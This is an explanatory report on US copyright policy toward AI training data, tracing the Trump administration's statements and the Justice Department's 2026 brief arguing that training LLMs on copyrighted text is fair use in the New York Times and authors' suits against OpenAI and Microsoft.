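# Trump administration policy on copyright and AI training data, and its brief supporting OpenAI

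## The lawsuit, fair use and the statement of interest

*In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* is a set of lawsuits in the federal trial court in Manhattan. Newspapers, digital publishers and book authors accuse OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its partner Microsoft of copying their work without permission to build large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text to predict and produce text. The companies argue that the copying is fair use, meaning unlicensed copying that section 107 of the US Copyright Act does not treat as infringement.

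On September 1, 2026, the US Justice Department, which is not a party to any of the suits, told the court that training an LLM on copyrighted text is fair use. In the 20-page brief, the Trump administration sided with OpenAI and departed from the position of the US Copyright Office, whose May 2025 report on AI training treated the question as dependent on the facts of each case.

### The case against OpenAI and Microsoft

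The Authors Guild, an advocacy group for writers, sued OpenAI in September 2023, alleging that the company had fed authors' books into its models. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. Other rights holders filed suits in several parts of the country, and in April 2025 a dozen similar cases went to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, as Hendrix recounts in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026). In this arrangement, called multidistrict litigation, one judge manages the shared pretrial work, while each suit keeps its own plaintiffs and claims.

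The news plaintiffs include the Times, the Daily News and other newspapers, The Intercept, the Center for Investigative Reporting and the digital publisher Ziff Davis. The book authors, including George R.R. Martin and Jodi Picoult, want to sue as a class, on behalf of other authors in the same position. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) noted on November 20 that the judge had not yet certified that class. Until he does, the authors' case covers only the people named in it.

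The two groups' complaints differ somewhat. Associated Press' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (2026) describes the Times's complaint as one about unfair competition, in which OpenAI takes the newspaper's investment in reporting and uses it to build substitutes for the newspaper. The authors put more weight on where OpenAI got their books. In their motion, according to the Authors Guild (2026), they ask the court to rule that OpenAI and Microsoft infringed by pirating the works as well as by copying them for training.

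Judge Stein has dismissed some claims but has not ended any of the main suits. He let the authors proceed with a claim about ChatGPT's answers because a reasonable jury could find some answers substantially similar to the books, as Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) reports. He dismissed Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had unlawfully circumvented robots.txt, a file that asks automated visitors to leave certain pages of a website alone. He found that such a file is only a request and does not control access. On August 6, 2026, he dismissed further claims in the Times and Ziff Davis cases, according to *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI's own account of the litigation.

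On September 4, three days after the Justice Department's filing, OpenAI, Microsoft, five news organizations and the book authors all asked for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on questions where the material facts are not in genuine dispute. Each side based its motion on a different number. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026) reports that the publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken, while OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs, or about one in every 830,000. Both counts could be right, because the publishers were measuring what went into the models and OpenAI was measuring what came out. A good part of the legal dispute is over which of these measures should matter.

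In an October setback for the plaintiffs, Judge Stein struck from the evidence a study suggesting that AI-written books were displacing human-written ones, after OpenAI argued that its author had failed to disclose a funding conflict. The author denies any conflict, but the plaintiffs did not oppose the motion (Albanese, 2026, *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Late in the month, the news organizations filed their opposition to the companies' motions. Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports their warning that the companies want a world in which they can freely copy entire articles.

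On November 6 Judge Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs, which are filed by non-parties offering to inform the court. Kang thinks the number is probably a record for a copyright case at the trial level, and counts 29 briefs for the plaintiffs, 19 for the defendants and 8 for neither. The parties' own final briefs were due the same day, with oral argument to be scheduled afterwards. On November 11 Hendrix wrote that the judge would "soon take up" the fair use question, and the motions were still pending when Kang surveyed the briefs on November 20.

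### One article, three stages

The Justice Department's brief, which The Intercept's *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) reproduces, takes its description of how a developer makes an LLM from an April 2025 opinion by Judge Stein. Copying may occur at three stages: acquisition, training and output. A hypothetical 2,000-word Times investigation into a hospital chain's billing, for example, could be copied at each stage.

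The developer first acquires the article, either by having a program visit the web page or by obtaining a dataset that somebody else compiled. It then has a complete copy of the text on its servers, among a vast number of other documents, before any model has learned anything. The questions at this stage concern how the developer got the copy, such as whether the program went around a paywall or, for books, whether the file came from a pirate site.

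In training, the developer copies the article again, and software converts the text into numbers that each stand for a word or a fragment of one. The model predicts each fragment from the ones before it. After each round of predictions, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal values to make the correct fragments more likely next time. The hospital article goes through this process along with trillions of other fragments. At the end, the developer keeps the adjusted values, and no file inside the model is labeled as the article.

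How much of the article remains in those values is disputed. The law professor Matthew Sag, in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*, calls the influence of any single item "typically microscopic". He formally supports neither party, though he thinks training is highly transformative. He also concedes that models memorize some text and that a tiny percentage can be a large number. If a model memorized 0.001 percent of ten trillion fragments, that would be 100 million fragments.

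Suppose someone asks ChatGPT about the chain's billing. The output, which is the text the user sees, may give the facts in new wording, and copyright does not protect facts. It may instead reproduce paragraphs of the investigation word for word or nearly so, which is called regurgitation. Or the product may look up the article when the user asks and write its answer from the fetched page, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). RAG relies on a new copy of the article, so it works whether or not the article was in the training data.

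One can therefore approve of the copying at one stage and object to it at another, as the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, does. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that the foundation told the court that training the models behind ChatGPT was likely fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely is not. The Justice Department acknowledges that each stage may raise its own legal questions and limits its argument to training.

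### The four factors

Fair use is a defense, so OpenAI and Microsoft have to establish it. Section 107 lists four factors, which *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (Dunning and Bepko, 2026) sets out. They apply to the hospital investigation roughly as follows.

1. The purpose and character of the use. A judge asks what the copier was doing with the article. Reprinting it for readers serves the purpose the Times already serves. Copying for a new purpose or with a new character is transformative use, and it weighs towards fair use. Whether the copier is making money counts here too.
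2. The nature of the copyrighted work. Copyright protects a novel more strongly than a factual report, and copying an unpublished work is harder to excuse than copying a published one. The investigation is factual and published, which helps OpenAI somewhat. A novel by Martin would help it less.
3. The amount used. Training takes the whole article, which ordinarily counts against the copier. It may count for less if the new purpose requires the whole text and the public sees little of it afterwards.
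4. The effect on the market for the work, or on its value. If people read the chatbot's version in place of the article, the Times loses readers and the factor weighs against fair use. Lost licensing fees may count as well. The parties disagree about which losses belong here at all.

A judge weighs the four factors together, so a side can win three of them and still lose. In AI cases, the parties argue mostly about the first and fourth factors, and the judge's conclusions on those tend to decide the other two.

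Judge Stein must follow precedent from the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York. Dunning and Bepko expect two Second Circuit decisions to guide him, both written by Judge Pierre Leval: *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), which upheld Google's scanning of books to make them searchable, and *Romanova v. Amilus* (2025). In *Romanova*, Leval's discussion of the fourth factor centers on whether the new use makes the original's protected expression available to the public as a substitute. The Times wants the case decided on higher-court precedent and not on the recent trial-court rulings about AI, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). The Times has an obvious reason for this, since the best-known of those rulings favored the developers.

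### What other courts have decided

In June 2025 two federal judges in the Northern District of California ruled within days of each other in cases about LLMs trained on books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, made fair use of copyrighted books by training on them. He called the technology "spectacularly" transformative. But he refused to excuse the copies Anthropic had downloaded from pirate sites and kept in a permanent, general-purpose library, including books it might never use for training. That claim was headed for trial when Anthropic settled with the authors for $1.5 billion.

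In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vincent Chhabria found Meta's use of books to train its Llama models "highly transformative" and granted the company summary judgment. He considered the authors' main theories of harm "clear losers", and the authors had produced no evidence that Llama reproduced their protected expression or cost them sales. He also raised the theory that AI output might flood the market for human-written work, but ruled against the authors on it because they had offered nothing to support it. PYMNTS quotes him as cautioning that training would fail as fair use "in many circumstances", which could encourage authors with better evidence to sue.

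The two judges also disagreed about piracy. Alsup treated the building of the pirated library as a use that needed its own justification. Chhabria thought the source of the books did "not move the needle", given how transformative the training was and how little harm the authors had shown. But he did not clear Meta of the authors' separate claim that it had passed pirated books on to other users by downloading through a file-sharing network. JD Supra's *Out of the Shadow Library* notes that neither side had asked for summary judgment on that claim. The disagreement matters in New York because the book authors there make piracy a large part of their case.

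The third decision went against the developer. Ross Intelligence, a startup, built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. Ross trained it on about 25,000 memos that a contractor had written using thousands of headnotes, the short statements of law that Thomson Reuters's editors write for its research service, Westlaw. In February 2025, a Delaware court rejected Ross's fair use defense for 2,243 headnotes. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, affirmed that decision on September 29, 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports that this was the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

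Both sides in New York can use the opinion. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", in which Ross aspired to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. The Times can argue the same about a chatbot that answers questions about the news. OpenAI can reply that Ross's tool, as the court noted, was not generative and only returned passages from existing opinions. The Justice Department filed its brief four weeks before the decision, so the brief could not take it into account.

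*The Fair Use Triangle* (2025), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks these suits, counted two decisions for fair use and one against as of October. The Third Circuit has since upheld the decision against fair use, which leaves the tally unchanged. Both decisions on generative LLMs favored the developers, but they came from trial judges in a single district and don't bind Judge Stein. According to Sag, Stein's ruling will be the first on LLM training in the Second Circuit and the first anywhere on news publishers' claims.

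A decision in another case may come first. Universal Music Group and two other music companies are suing Anthropic over song lyrics, and Judge Eumi Lee heard argument in San Jose on October 21, 2026 without ruling, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). She seems skeptical of Anthropic's position. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that she called the company's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about which kinds of output were at issue.

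### What a statement of interest is

The Justice Department filed its brief as a statement of interest under 28 U.S.C. § 517, which allows the Department to send its lawyers to "attend to the interests of the United States" in a lawsuit to which the government is not a party. The Department says its interests in this case are a competitive American AI industry, national security and the correct reading of federal copyright law.

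Sag, in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, calls the statement of interest basically the government's equivalent of an amicus brief. A private group needs the judge's permission to file an amicus brief, which is why Judge Stein had to approve the 56 amicus briefs. The government can file its statement without permission, and the courts that the Department cites have read section 517 as setting no deadline. Sag adds that the government uses these statements sparingly. The Associate Attorney General signed this one, which struck Sag as unusual, though he says he does not know whether it is.

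The statement of interest does not bind Judge Stein, and Sag says the judge is free to ignore it, though Sag agrees with most of the Department's argument and considers the filing a huge victory for OpenAI. Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) describes its weight as advisory and reports that it appears to be the first time the US government has taken a position in the AI training suits. OpenAI quickly used the statement, publishing excerpts on October 30 from 20 filings on its side, with the United States government last on the list.

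For simplicity, the Department discusses only the Times and OpenAI, but it says its legal arguments apply similarly to the other parties, including the book authors. It does not contend that the government authorized any of the copying. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1498, if a company copies a work for the government and with its authorization, the copyright owner must sue the United States instead of the company. The brief does not give OpenAI that protection. Even if the court fully accepted the Department's position, the case would not be over, because the authors' piracy claims concern how works were acquired and other claims concern ChatGPT's answers.

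### Who makes copyright policy in Washington

Federal courts interpret section 107 case by case, and only Congress can amend it. Four other bodies try to influence the result. The White House sets the administration's policy and recommends legislation to Congress, as it did on March 20, 2026, in its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. The Justice Department represents the United States in court. The Copyright Office, which is part of the Library of Congress and led by the Register of Copyrights, registers works and advises Congress on copyright law. Dunning and Bepko note that its guidance on AI training does not bind the courts. The Patent and Trademark Office, part of the Commerce Department, grants patents, registers trademarks, and advises the president, through the Commerce Secretary, on intellectual property policy, including copyright.

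## What the administration said about training data before the brief

The White House took fourteen months to put a position on training data in writing. Until March 2026, President Trump and his advisers discussed the subject in a speech, on a podcast and on social media. The formal documents from that period did not address it, except for one that included three words about copyright.

### The January 2025 order and the public comments

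On January 23, 2025, three days after returning to office, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which does not mention copyright. Its one-sentence policy section commits the United States to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump also told officials to review everything the government had done under President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which he had already revoked. Biden's order had at least referred to investing in AI while "tackling novel intellectual property" questions.

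An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. The president cannot use one to amend the Copyright Act or tell a judge how to apply section 107. Trump's order also ends with a standard clause under which it creates no right enforceable in court, so OpenAI could not have used it as a defense. Trump did use the order to give a group of advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan. The Department of Justice later quoted the order's sentence about dominance in its brief to Judge Stein to explain the government's interest in the case.

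To prepare the plan, the White House science office invited public comments from February 6 to March 15. NITRD, the federal office that collected them, posted 10,068 responses.

OpenAI's 15-page submission, dated March 13, spends about a page on copyright. OpenAI (2025) argued that fair use already covers training, because its models extract patterns from works and the company trains them not to reproduce those works for the public. It gave fair use much of the credit for America's lead in AI startups and investment. In the European Union, by contrast, rights holders can opt out of data mining, which leaves developers less sure of what they may use.

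OpenAI then turned to competition with China. It said Chinese developers would have "unfettered access to data", including copyrighted data, and that if American companies were left without fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over." OpenAI gave no estimate of how much worse an American model would be without the disputed material, so this part of the argument rests on assertion. Elsewhere in the submission, OpenAI listed the United States among the democracies that "do not clearly protect AI training by statute". That is accurate, since section 107 does not mention AI, and it may also explain why OpenAI wanted the government's help despite being so confident of its legal position.

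In its submission, OpenAI asked the government to shape international negotiations on copyright, assess how much data American firms can get, and open up more of the government's own data. It also asked officials to monitor "ongoing litigation" and to consider "weighing in where fundamental, pro-innovation principles are at risk." Google made a similar case for "balanced copyright rules" in its own submission. Engadget's *OpenAI and Google ask for a government exemption* described both submissions as requests for an exemption, but OpenAI's list of proposals does not include one.

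OpenAI named no case when it made that last request, though it was a defendant in several, including the Times's suit. Nearly eighteen months later, the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI. The request may not have prompted the brief, since other companies wanted the same thing and, by 2026, the president and his AI adviser had both publicly sided with the industry. But it does show that OpenAI was considering government support in court, as well as legislation, from the administration's first months.

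The Copyright Alliance, which represents creators and copyright owners, submitted its own comments on March 14. Its *Request for Information* (2025) urged the White House to write the plan with respect for "longstanding copyright laws and policies". Both the Alliance and OpenAI, which had called the fair use doctrine "longstanding", asked the White House to defend existing law, but they disagreed about what that law was.

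### Sacks on the first rulings

While the White House was drafting the plan, Judge Alsup ruled in Anthropic's favor on training. David Sacks, then Trump's special adviser for AI and crypto (usually called the AI czar), welcomed the decision on social media. "There must be a fair use concept for training data," he wrote, or models "would be crippled." He added that China would train on all the data regardless, and that the United States would lose the AI race without fair use.

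ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI Czar David Sacks praises report of Judge Alsup's fair use decision* (2025), which reprinted the post on July 1, noted that Sacks was commenting on an excerpt from a news report that did not mention Alsup's ruling against Anthropic over its library of pirated books. His view of that ruling was therefore unclear.

Sacks gave a fuller explanation on the June 28 edition of the *All-In* podcast. *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Staves Left's AI Copyright* (2025), an article from MRC Free Speech America, a conservative advocacy group that shares his position, quotes him at length. He said that training converts millions of documents into a mathematical representation of how words relate to one another by position. He called this "a transformation of the underlying work" and compared it to a person who reads widely and then forms a point of view. But if a model produces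 something identical to a protected work, he said, "obviously, that's a violation."

That is close to the argument developers make in court, and Sacks could cite a favorable ruling for it. But he used "transformation" in an engineer's sense. Converting text into numbers changes its form, but a judge deciding whether a use is transformative looks mainly at its purpose. A company could convert a novel into numbers, convert it back and sell it, and nobody would call that fair use. In Sacks's account, only the claim that the model goes on to produce something of its own bears on the legal test.

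Neither the post nor the podcast committed the government to anything. But Sacks was one of the officials Trump's January order had made responsible for the action plan, so one might have expected the plan to include his view that fair use was essential.

### An action plan without copyright

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the plan's policy sections in its entry *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). As reproduced there, they never use the word "copyright". The phrase "intellectual property" appears once, in a passage about the risk that hackers or insiders might steal from American AI developers.

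In the plan, the White House called high-quality data "a national strategic asset" and wanted the country to build the world's largest scientific datasets. Its proposed data measures cover biology, materials science, federal statistics and federally funded research, but not news articles or novels.

Even if they had, the plan could not have settled much. It recommends actions for federal agencies, such as finding and repealing rules that hinder AI, but no agency can repeal a statute such as section 107.

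Georgetown Law's *Trump Administration Unveils AI Action Plan* called the plan's silence on copyright "a surprising snub to the AI industry". The Recording Academy, which represents musicians, called it "a small yet meaningful victory" for creators. Maria Pallante, president of the Association of American Publishers, thanked the administration for consulting her organization during the drafting, according to Publishers Weekly's *Trump's AI Action Plan Would Nuke Copyright Law* (2025). Her group pointed out that the plan did not include the reduction in copyright protection that some technology companies had wanted.

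The relief ended a few hours later, when Trump raised the subject himself that afternoon at a summit in Washington to launch the plan. His remarks appeared to be unscripted. The think tank IPI's *President Trump's Comments on Copyright & AI (excerpt)* gives a transcript. Trump said a successful AI program was impossible if developers were supposed to pay for "every single article, book or anything else" that went into it, because paying for it all was "not doable". He compared a model to a person who gains knowledge from a book without violating copyright or making "deals with every content provider". He also said that China was not paying and that Americans needed to play by the same rules. Like Sacks, he made an exception for copying, saying "Of course, you can't copy or plagiarize an article".

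Trump's practical objection is that the negotiations would be endless, with "thousands for every time we use AI". If so, that is as much a reason to find a simpler way to pay as a reason not to pay. His legal objection is that learning from a text does not infringe copyright. But a person can read the Times's investigation into hospital billing without copying it, while a developer copies it to train a model, which is why AI companies need a fair use defense. The comparison to a human reader can still support that defense by suggesting that the copying has a legitimate purpose.

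According to Publishers Weekly, Trump also told the audience that advisers had warned him his position would be unpopular. The audience received it well.

Administration officials then told Politico that the courts should decide the question, and Complete Music Update (2025) reported that they gave the same reason for the plan's silence. It suggested that the president's team might expect the courts to side with the AI companies, as the first two judges to rule on generative models had just done. That is speculation, but it fits Trump's and Sacks's remarks at the time better than Georgetown Law's theory of a snub does. An administration that expects to win in court has little reason to antagonize publishers by addressing the question in the plan.

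Keith Kupferschmid, the head of the Copyright Alliance, accepted what the officials said. In The Capitol Forum's *How Courts Interpret Copyright in the Age of AI*, he said that the missing copyright section had not much surprised his group and that the issue was "going to play out in the courts". Whitford and Robertson (2025), in *With AI training 'fair use' take, Trump wades into debate*, likewise wrote that a speech alone would not settle the question, which seemed bound for the Supreme Court. Others responded to Trump's argument itself. Robert Thomson, the chief executive of News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, replied in August to the comparison with China. Publishers Weekly's *News Corp Chief Robert Thomson Stands Up for Copyright* (2025) quotes him as saying that "America's advantage is ingenuity".

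Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, presented the plan to a Senate subcommittee on September 10. His written statement in *AI've Got a Plan* (Kratsios, 2025) describes it as "a giant leap" for American AI dominance, also the theme of the January order. Kratsios later shared responsibility for the document in which the White House finally took a written position on training.

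### The December 2025 order

Lobbying continued through the fall. In November, Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group partly funded by Google, asked the administration to declare that AI training is fair use. Pedigo (2025) responded on behalf of Digital Content Next, a trade body for online publishers, in *Chamber of Progress asks for blank check for big tech*. He warned that such a declaration would devalue publishers' content and reduce their chances of licensing it.

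Trump's supporters were divided. Steve Bannon, his former chief strategist, and several allies wrote to Attorney General Pam Bondi and to Kratsios, attacking the claim that American companies need fair use to beat China. They called it "un-American and absurd", according to a New York Post report quoted by the blogger Currier, and pointed out that copyright industries contribute more than $2 trillion to the economy. Justice Department lawyers later made the argument about China that the group had attacked.

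On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It mainly targets state regulation. Trump wanted Congress to replace what he called "50 discordant" state standards with a single light national one. He wrote in the opening section that the national standard should also protect children and communities, prevent censorship, and ensure that "copyrights are respected."

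Those three words are the order's only reference to the subject. A publisher could read them as a promise that developers would need permission, but OpenAI could accept them just as easily, because a company that makes fair use of a work has respected its copyright. The phrase appears in the statement of purpose, outside the sections that instruct officials, and the order ends with the usual clause stating that it creates no enforceable rights.

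Trump created an AI Litigation Task Force at the Justice Department and made challenging state AI laws its "sole responsibility". His order does not direct the task force to take part in copyright suits between private parties, nor does it direct the Justice Department to take a side on fair use.

The order's practical contribution to copyright policy was section 8, in which Trump directed the special adviser for AI and crypto, then Sacks, and the assistant for science and technology, Kratsios, to draft a legislative recommendation for Congress.

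### The Framework

The White House published the result, its *National Policy Framework* (2026), on March 20, 2026. The Framework covers seven subjects, from child safety to the preemption of state laws, and the third is "Respecting Intellectual Property Rights and Supporting Creators". CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the Framework as a non-binding list of recommendations that contains no directives for the executive branch. Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) says Congress would have to enact any of it.

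The copyright section opens with the general aim of protecting creators, publishers and innovators from "AI-generated outputs that infringe their protected content". The previous summer, Sacks and Trump had also located infringement in what the model produces. Four recommendations follow.

The White House wrote that the administration believes "training of AI models on copyrighted material does not violate copyright laws", but that it "acknowledges arguments to the contrary exist" and therefore supports "allowing the Courts to ...". It then asked Congress not to take "any actions that would impact the judiciary's resolution" of the fair use question.

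The Framework was the first of the administration's major AI policy documents to take a position on training. Recording Academy's *White House Proposes New National Framework for AI* says the Framework "reiterates" the White House's view. Trump and Sacks had expressed that view aloud, but it was not in the two earlier orders or the action plan.

The belief covers AI models in general, including image and music generators as well as LLMs. It does not distinguish between developers who bought books and those who downloaded them from pirate sites, a difference on which Alsup and Chhabria had already disagreed. In the Framework, the White House gave no reasons for the belief, did not analyze the four fair use factors, and cited no cases.

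The rest of the recommendation depends on the admission that contrary arguments exist. If the White House had regarded the law as settled, it could have asked Congress to write the answer into the Copyright Act, which would have met OpenAI's complaint that no American statute clearly protects training. Instead, it asked Congress to leave the question alone. If Congress agreed, it would pass neither a bill exempting developers nor one requiring them to get consent, such as the bill Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in July 2025. Blocking a consent requirement is probably the larger effect in practice, because developers had won the only two decisions on generative LLMs and a freeze on legislation left them in the better position.

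The White House did not say whether the executive branch should also stay out. "Allowing the Courts to resolve this issue" could be a promise of restraint from the whole government, or it could mean only that the courts have the final say. Under the second reading, the Justice Department could give a court its view without contradicting the Framework. The text supports that reading somewhat better, because the White House asked only Congress to hold back. But a publisher who read the Framework in March would have had little warning that the government was about to file a brief supporting OpenAI.

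**Collective licensing.** The White House asked Congress to consider letting rights holders "collectively negotiate compensation from AI providers, without incurring antitrust liability". Under current law, competitors who agree on a price risk being sued for price-fixing. If the Times, the Daily News and a hundred local papers jointly demanded a set fee per article from OpenAI, they could be breaking antitrust law even if all their copyright claims were valid.

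The exemption would not oblige OpenAI to negotiate. The White House added that any such law should not address "when or whether such licensing is required", which again leaves that question to judges. The exemption's value to the newspapers therefore depends on the answer. If training without a license is infringement, the newspapers would be bargaining as a group over something OpenAI badly needs. If training is fair use, OpenAI could turn them down and train anyway, and they could sell only what the ruling did not cover, such as access to articles behind a paywall or the right to reproduce passages in ChatGPT's answers.

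The law professor Edward Lee sees no contradiction in believing that training is fair use while encouraging licenses. In *Trump's copyright deal* (2026), posted on his blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World the day the Framework came out, he describes the White House as trying to "thread the needle". He cites the precedent of Google, which won on fair use for image search and book search and still set up a program that pays news publishers. Lee is not a detached observer, as he notes that many of the White House's positions resemble ones he had already published. The Google example shows that a company may choose to pay when it does not have to, but not how much it would pay, or whom.

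The White House suggested a federal law against the unauthorized distribution or commercial use of digital replicas, which are AI-generated copies of a person's "voice, likeness, or other identifiable attributes". Copyright does not protect a voice or a face, since neither is a work that somebody wrote or recorded, so a singer whose voice a company imitates has to rely on state laws, which vary. The White House wanted exceptions for parody, satire, news reporting and other expression that the First Amendment protects, and it asked Congress to prevent people from abusing the law to suppress speech online.

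CSET says that parody and satire may be hard to distinguish from the uses Congress would ban. It also points out that the White House explicitly protected some state laws from federal preemption in the section on children, but did not do the same for state laws on deepfakes and identity in the section on creators. A federal law modeled on the creators section might therefore remove state protections that some performers already have.

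The replica proposal mostly doesn't address the New York plaintiffs' claims. It would help George R.R. Martin if somebody sold an audiobook imitating his voice, but it wouldn't apply to a model trained on his novels.

Finally, the White House asked Congress to keep watching how copyright precedents and enforcement develop, and to evaluate whether further action is needed to "fill potential gaps or provide additional protections for content creators". This is the part of the section most favorable to rights holders, but the White House set no date for the evaluation and did not say what would count as a gap. The evaluation seems consistent with the request that Congress stay out of fair use only if it waits until the courts have ruled.

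In its four recommendations, the White House used firmer language when it opposed action by Congress. It said Congress "should not" act on whether training is lawful or whether developers must buy licenses, but only that it "should consider" acting on licensing and replicas.

Since the summer of 2025, the White House had put in writing its belief that training is lawful, and it continued to defer to the courts. Sacks, Trump and the Framework all treated training as lawful and reproducing protected work in output as a violation. None of them addressed whether a developer may train on a pirated copy.

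### The June 2026 order

Trump signed one more major order on AI before the brief. Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), deals mainly with cybersecurity and voluntary government access to the most capable models before their release. Sacks had left his post by then but still had influence. In *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, Mitchell (2026) describes him as the "former AI czar" and reports that Trump put off signing a broader version in May after calls from him and other technology leaders.

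The order does not mention copyright or training data, and it does not repeat the belief stated in the Framework. Trump did make it national policy to protect "American ingenuity and intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries", but the measures that follow do not deal with creative works such as novels. They include keeping developers' models secure when the government gets early access to them. The White House's summary of the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), likewise mentions intellectual property together with cyberattacks. The action plan had used the term in much the same way a year earlier.

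Trump also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including those who use AI agents to "unlawfully access data" for a criminal or unlawful purpose. The order rests on existing criminal laws, including those on computer intrusion and wire fraud, and Trump did not connect it to the collection of training data. Someone could still conceivably try to apply it to a developer whose software gets around a paywall.

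The Justice Department still quoted the June order's language about encouraging innovation as further evidence of the government's interest in the New York case. The Framework was the only one of the administration's formal policy documents that the Department could draw on for the claim that training is lawful. The White House had given no legal reasoning in it, so the Department had to supply its own.

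## The Justice Department's argument that training is fair use

The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) applies fair use law to the training of LLMs in about half of its 19 pages of text, after describing the government's interest in the case, how developers build the models, and what the law says. It devotes two and a half pages to the first factor, the purpose and character of the use, and more than six to the fourth, the effect on the market. Both parts depend on the premise that training a model and answering a user's question are separate uses of a copyrighted work, so that a judge has to assess the training by itself.

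### Signatories and scope

The brief ends with the names of Stanley Woodward Jr., the associate attorney general; Brett Shumate, who heads the Civil Division; and Michael Weisbuch, Woodward's senior counsel, who signed it. Fischer and Flynn (2026) report in *Scoop* that no career antitrust attorneys signed it, although they sign many statements of interest. Their absence may matter more here than in an ordinary copyright case because the Department also predicts in the brief that licensing fees would give the largest technology companies an oligopoly, a kind of claim that its antitrust lawyers usually assess.

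The brief is captioned as relating to "All Matters" in the litigation, but the Department of Justice discusses parties other than the Times and OpenAI only in a two-sentence footnote. The Department asks whether "copying works in order to feed data into the model as learning material" is fair use. It calls these works "written works" or, more often, "text articles", and does not discuss training on photographs, films or recordings. Complete Music Update's *Donald Trump's DoJ says OpenAI should be able to do whatever it wants* (2026) points out that a defense that succeeds for text could still fail in a music case.

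The Department's argument is harder to extend from articles to novels than the footnote suggests. A novel has stronger protection under the second factor than a news report does, and the authors also have a piracy claim. But the Department's first-factor argument carries over fairly easily, since a developer trains on a novel in the same way as on an article.

### Treating each use separately

The Department takes its premise from *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision about a magazine's use of a Warhol portrait based on Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the musician Prince. The Court wrote that the same copying "may be fair when used for one purpose but not another", so a judge must analyze the specific use the plaintiff says is infringing.

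The brief gives several illustrations. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted home recording of television programs but warned that selling the recordings might be different. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the Court said that a parody sold for its own sake deserves more leeway than the same parody used in an advertisement. In *Authors Guild v. Google*, the Second Circuit separately analyzed and approved three things Google had done with scanned books: letting people search them, showing short snippets, and letting libraries download copies of books they had supplied.

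For the Times's hospital investigation, this means that OpenAI's copying of the article for training is one use, and ChatGPT's printing of three paragraphs from it would be another. Judge Stein could find the training fair even if he found the output infringing. The Department of Justice goes further and says that legal problems with outputs should not affect any part of the analysis of training, including whether it is transformative.

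The Department's examples don't quite establish that. They show that each use needs its own analysis, but a judge could analyze each use separately and still treat a model's output as evidence of what the developer trained it to do. If Judge Stein accepts the stronger version of the argument, the Times's examples of regurgitation would no longer bear on whether training is fair use. The fourth factor, market harm, would also easily favor OpenAI, because a copy that only a computer reads takes no readers from the Times. The Department also relies on this separation between training and output when it attacks market dilution, the theory that AI-written text can harm a work's market without copying from it.

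The Department is also inconsistent about outputs, counting the useful ones in favor of training while telling the judge to disregard the harmful ones. To show that training has a new purpose, it relies on outputs of the finished model, such as an edited email or a translated passage. It lists more useful outputs under the fourth factor, including help with writing stories and songs.

The Department could answer that purpose means what the developer intended, and that regurgitation is an accident. It describes such outputs as hypothetical or anomalous, but whether they are anomalous is a factual question that the parties dispute.

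### The first-factor argument

The Department starts from the test in *Campbell*. A judge asks whether the new use merely supplants the original or "adds something new, with a further purpose or different character".

The brief then describes how training uses an article, partly in the Times's own words. In a complaint of August 21, 2026, the newspaper alleged that OpenAI's models predict the words likely to follow a piece of text, based on potentially billions of examples. The Department infers that OpenAI copies an article to learn statistical patterns, "including vocabulary, syntax, and knowledge", rather than to duplicate its expression.

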